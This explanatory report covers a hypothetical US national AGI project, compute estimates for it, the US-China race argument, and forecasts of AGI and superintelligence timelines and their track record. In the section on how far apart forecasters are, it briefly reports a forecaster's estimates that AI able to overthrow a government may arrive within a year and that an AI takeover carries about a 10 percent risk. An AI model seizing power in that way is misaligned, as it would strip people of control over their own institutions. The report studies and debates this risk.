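By December 2026 the prediction had not come true, but its deadline had not passed. Officials talk about AI in the terms Aschenbrenner expected, and AI has advanced about as quickly as his argument requires. But there is no joint venture, and Congress has been unwilling to fund even the much smaller Genesis Mission in full. Both facts are only mild evidence against the prediction, because Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late, when the military importance of AI was obvious.

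The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports part of the argument. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that an enemy might control. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

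In August a court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, but the ruling in that case still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon wants control over how it uses frontier AI, as Aschenbrenner expected. But it tried to push a leading developer out of its supply chain, whereas a government preparing to take over AGI development would want that developer involved. The dispute also suggests that the government might never take over, because it may not need to own companies it can already pressure through contracts, export controls and the courts.

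### How large could a national project be?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimated that a national project could have trained a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and 200 times the rough guess of 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview. Berg and Ho estimated that such a project would put training compute about two years ahead of its trend.

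They started with past projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in a year, or $122 billion at today's size of the economy. The space agency NASA received about 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. Their calculation for three years of spending at the Apollo level is:

compute = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2

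The first factor, 0.8, is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips improving by 30 percent a year. An H100 chip does about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second for each dollar it costs, and a 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and using less precise numbers doubles their speed. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

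As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed the project would take over most of the country's AI chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Planned gas-fired power plants could supply that much if the government gave the project priority.

Four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, more than this estimate assumed for a national project. That is about 2.4 percent of the GDP that Berg and Ho used, or three times the Apollo peak. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a single 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus will take time to fill, but it is larger than the whole project that Berg and Ho imagined.

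A state could still concentrate compute that is now split among companies. The five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If compute grows fourfold a year, pooling these five developers' compute would bring the largest possible training run forward by about eleven months. Berg and Ho also estimated that pooling alone would gain about a year.

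The gain could be much smaller, partly because a larger training run is only one source of progress. Berg and Ho warn that developers need time for trial runs before they can safely train a much larger model, and that a war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and cut off its chips. Pooling would also end the competition between companies, which has pushed each of them to catch up quickly.

### The race argument

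The usual argument for a national project is that a rival will otherwise build AGI first. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed the American project, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. If two rival governments both reason this way, each speeds up because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer to go slowly.

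Whether they are trapped depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. The table gives invented values for one state, where higher is better.

| Outcome for one state | Winning is the best result | Racing endangers the winner too |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It speeds up and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both speed up | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival speeds up | 1 | 1 |

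If winning the race is the best result for a state, it does better by speeding up whatever its rival does, so its promise to hold back can't be trusted without a penalty for breaking it. If racing could also end in disaster for the winner, each state does best by holding back as long as the other does. Each would then race only out of fear that the other will, and reliable inspections could be enough to stop both from racing.

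Most critics of the race argument think the second column is closer to the truth. Katja Grace argued in 2022 that calling AI an arms race assumes the winner can control what it has built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues instead that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would alarm China so much that it might sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on data centres.

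Others doubt that China's government is in this race. The AI Plus plan is about adopting AI, and the introduction to the commission's 2024 report lists AI with aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries that China wants to dominate. This is weak evidence of a race to AGI. But some Chinese companies openly pursue AGI, and the draft export controls suggest that the government considers advanced models strategically important. If China's government is not yet racing, an American crash programme could also prompt it to start.

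So far, the race argument has probably affected the pace of AI progress more by discouraging limits than by attracting public money. Axios (2025) reported that politicians in both American parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, when neither the administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI companies much.

### Attempts at agreement

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on limits on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

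The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. If two states were each willing to hold back as long as they could trust the other, they would need independent checks. But the compact is only a proposal, and nothing announced so far would limit how fast anyone develops AI. Earlier efforts were even weaker. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

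### How to tell whether a state has changed the pace

To drive progress, a state-run project would have to produce a frontier model earlier than companies would have. If it were two years ahead in training compute, as in Berg and Ho's estimate, its largest run would use about 16 times as much compute as the trend predicts. Its model should also score well above the existing trend on capability tests.

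The best evidence that export controls work would be a Chinese lag that grows after the United States tightens the rules and shrinks after it loosens them. Any effect would take months to appear, because developers can keep using the chips they already have. Researchers could test the effect of government help with land and power by comparing how long companies take to open data centres on federal sites and on similar private ones.

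The effect of funding is easier to test in the Genesis Mission than in most programmes. Its first large call for projects drew more than 5,000 submissions for $293 million, so the Department of Energy could compare teams that narrowly won funding with teams that narrowly missed it. That would show whether the money speeds up science, but not whether it speeds up AI.

A secret project would be the hardest to judge. Outsiders might first notice leading researchers disappearing from their companies, or large numbers of chips that Nvidia had sold but no company seemed to be using.

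## When do forecasters expect AGI and superintelligence, and how accurate have they been?

Some well-known forecasters now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. Others who follow the field just as closely expect full automation around 2040, and AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave even later dates. Most forecasters underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, although earlier generations of AI researchers usually overestimated it. Many of the latest revisions followed a single report, METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

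### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend, which assumes that the trend will continue and that the forecaster knows which point on it counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project has used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder (AC) will exist. An AI company with an AC would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

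In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent time horizon of about an hour. If an AC needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), that is 11 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, the AC arrives in autumn 2029. If an AC instead needs three working years and each doubling takes 5.5 months, it arrives in late 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved from the slower pair of assumptions to the faster one in the spring (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). His new median was mid-2028, which is earlier than even the faster pair gives, so he also expected the trend to speed up.

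Modellers try to predict that speed-up by simulating research automation. They write equations for the feedback loop and run them many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as the return to research. The spread of dates depends on the values they allow. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* acknowledges that it has to rely partly on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

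Survey forecasts rely on the assumption that people who work on AI can also predict it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) questioned 2,778 researchers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher gives AGI a 90 percent chance by 2040 and another gives it 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the combined median is 2040, although one expects AGI well before then and the other well after. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

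Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's estimates so that their errors partly cancel, which works only if people make different errors. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. It has also worked with METR on conditional questions, which separate disagreement about how soon AI will improve from disagreement about what would happen next. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters considered how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027.

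### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by another member of the team, says his median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the post, which places the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

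The most likely year can come well before the median. If 2027 has a 20 percent chance and each of the next ten years has an 8 percent chance, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2031.

The team's forecasts moved later for most of 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table gives the milestone for each forecast because dates for different milestones aren't comparable.

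| When they made the forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 |
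| November 2026 | Whole team | SAR | During 2027 |

Lifland pushed his forecast back in July, partly because of corrections to the AI Futures Project's model and partly because METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down. In December, the project replaced the model with one that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened. Measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's 12-month takeoff would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65 percent figure grouped predictions by category, and counting each prediction separately gave a median of 84 percent. AI's help with research was much further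 behind, at 17 percent of the predicted level.

In April, the forecast dates moved earlier because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and the newest models continued to follow it. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again and added a new method, which extrapolates the growth in coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the amount above 1. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the amount above 1 doubles every six months, uplift will reach 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

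### The update of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic then abruptly changed the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though nine months earlier AI's help with research had been the scenario's weak point.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. On 10 November the whole team brought its forecast for a SAR forward to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

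| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
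| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The extrapolation of research taste assumes that the recent pace continues without speeding up. It gives two dates, one that ignores uncertainty about the model's settings and one that includes it. The uplift method relies on self-reports, which may be too high, but Lifland and colleagues think that assuming exponential growth may also be too cautious. The method based on the capabilities index gives December if the self-reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model assumes that software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

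Even when forecasters agree on the data, their choice of curve can move a date by most of a year. AI led about 1 percent of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, AI will lead 90 percent of the work in late November 2027. If the share instead follows a logistic S-curve through the same two points, it will reach 90 percent around the start of February 2027. Neither date is a forecast for a SAR, since people could still be doing the most important tenth of the work.

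The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further speed-ups from automation. In most of the runs that match METR's finding, AI's research taste is at least as good as a median researcher's by September 2026. When the team also required the runs to show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because most of the matching runs had been growing faster than that.

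Filtering the runs in this way assumes that METR's estimate is correct, but a surprising result could also come from an error in the measurement rather than in the model. If an acceleration of at least 1.7 had only a 4 percent chance beforehand, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with such an acceleration as without it to raise that chance to 50 percent. METR's evidence is probably not that strong by itself, since METR would not be surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong, but their preliminary analysis didn't establish why.

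### How far apart are forecasters now?

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in November. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, or plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

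Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He estimates a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows progress (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an actual takeover next year lower, at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two estimates are compatible because an AI that could overthrow a government might not try.

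The clearest disagreement is between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who led the study of research returns in chess software. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. Both considered the gap fairly small, since even a 20 percent chance would call for a serious plan.

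| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65 percent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |
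| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover in the next year | About 10 percent |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | Above 50 percent |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | Around 20 percent |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
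| Metaculus, as reported in early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About five years from 2025 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of all occupations | Median 2116 |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers about an intelligence explosion can be compared directly, as can the two forecasts of a SAR in 2027. Most of the other rows describe different events. For instance, Patel's 2030 forecast is for an AI that is better than every expert, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is for one that has automated all work, which could happen years later. The ten-year gap may therefore overstate how much they disagree.

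The researchers gave their 2047 date before the first reasoning models came out, when their forecasts had only just begun to move. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in a similar 2019 survey, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). People who answered both surveys moved their median from 2062 to 2076, so they expected to wait 11 years longer than they had in 2016. The overall median was still 2060 in 2022. In the next survey, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, it fell to 2047, and the median for full automation fell from 2164 to 2116.

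The Forecasting Research Institute has tended to ask its expert panel about narrower developments that can be checked. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The median expert also expected 15 percent of adults to use AI for companionship every day, about 2.5 times the share at the time. These are large changes, but the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

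Metaculus users have changed their forecasts much more. Sarma and colleagues write that users' estimates for the site's "weak" and "strong" definitions of AGI went from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even though some of the criteria involve robots.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

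| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
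| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
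| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

The mathematics forecast, from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers, was off by about 28 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were closer. They gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, but most of the other errors were in the same direction.

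Three of Todd's five formal forecasts are within his stated range, but progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, was much faster than he predicted. His median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He thinks *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, with real events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story.

These errors largely share one cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. A forecaster who missed on mathematics, coding and time horizons for that reason made a single mistake. The period also favoured people who habitually predict fast progress, so we can't tell from it whether they have good judgement or were lucky.

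How accurate forecasters appear also depends on which questions are considered. Todd concentrates on his own forecasts and on the panel's questions, most of which concern benchmark scores and revenue. Such questions can be settled within a year or two, and many of the benchmarks test the kinds of task that AI has been improving at fastest. Forecasters who expected little economic change by now were right.

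AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression, because it tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a low success rate is unsurprising. Some of the failures may also turn out to be wrong only about timing, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

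Older predictions failed by much wider margins. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it shows how wrong experts can be but not how often forecasters are wrong. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the century. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

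Today's forecasters have measured trends to work from, which Simon and Minsky lacked. These trends help most with questions about the next year or two. Todd's rule that developments take one to three times as long as company leaders predict is also based on predictions about the next year or two. In early 2026, some of those leaders were predicting AGI within one to four years. Under Todd's rule, it would arrive between 2027 and 2038, but nobody knows whether the rule holds over such periods. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few settled forecasts to measure anyone's calibration, and no forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date has yet come true.

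### Are forecasters all reacting to the same report?

These forecasters rely largely on the same evidence, METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Patel cites it as his first example of AI speeding up AI research, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as one of the most prominent reactions to it. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that he shortened his timelines further after listening to Christiano.

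The forecasters also influence one another directly. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel with significant parts of the essay in which he announced his change of mind. Patel interviewed Christiano three days after publishing it, and METR grew out of Christiano's research centre. These ties make the forecasters' agreement less informative, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

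Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance of a SAR in 2027, and thinks the findings in METR's report would be 80 percent likely if a SAR were that close and 30 percent likely if it weren't. The report should raise the reader's estimate to 40 percent. If five forecasters then say the report changed their minds, the reader learns little more. A reader who left out the report and counted each announcement as separate, equally strong evidence would wrongly reach 97 percent.

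The revisions have some independent support. Patel argues mainly from AI's progress in mathematics, which is evidence that doesn't come from METR. The AI Futures Project had been moving its dates earlier since April because of coding results. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months before METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some have now overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

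Kokotajlo and Erdil have made predictions for 2027 that don't depend on METR's estimate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
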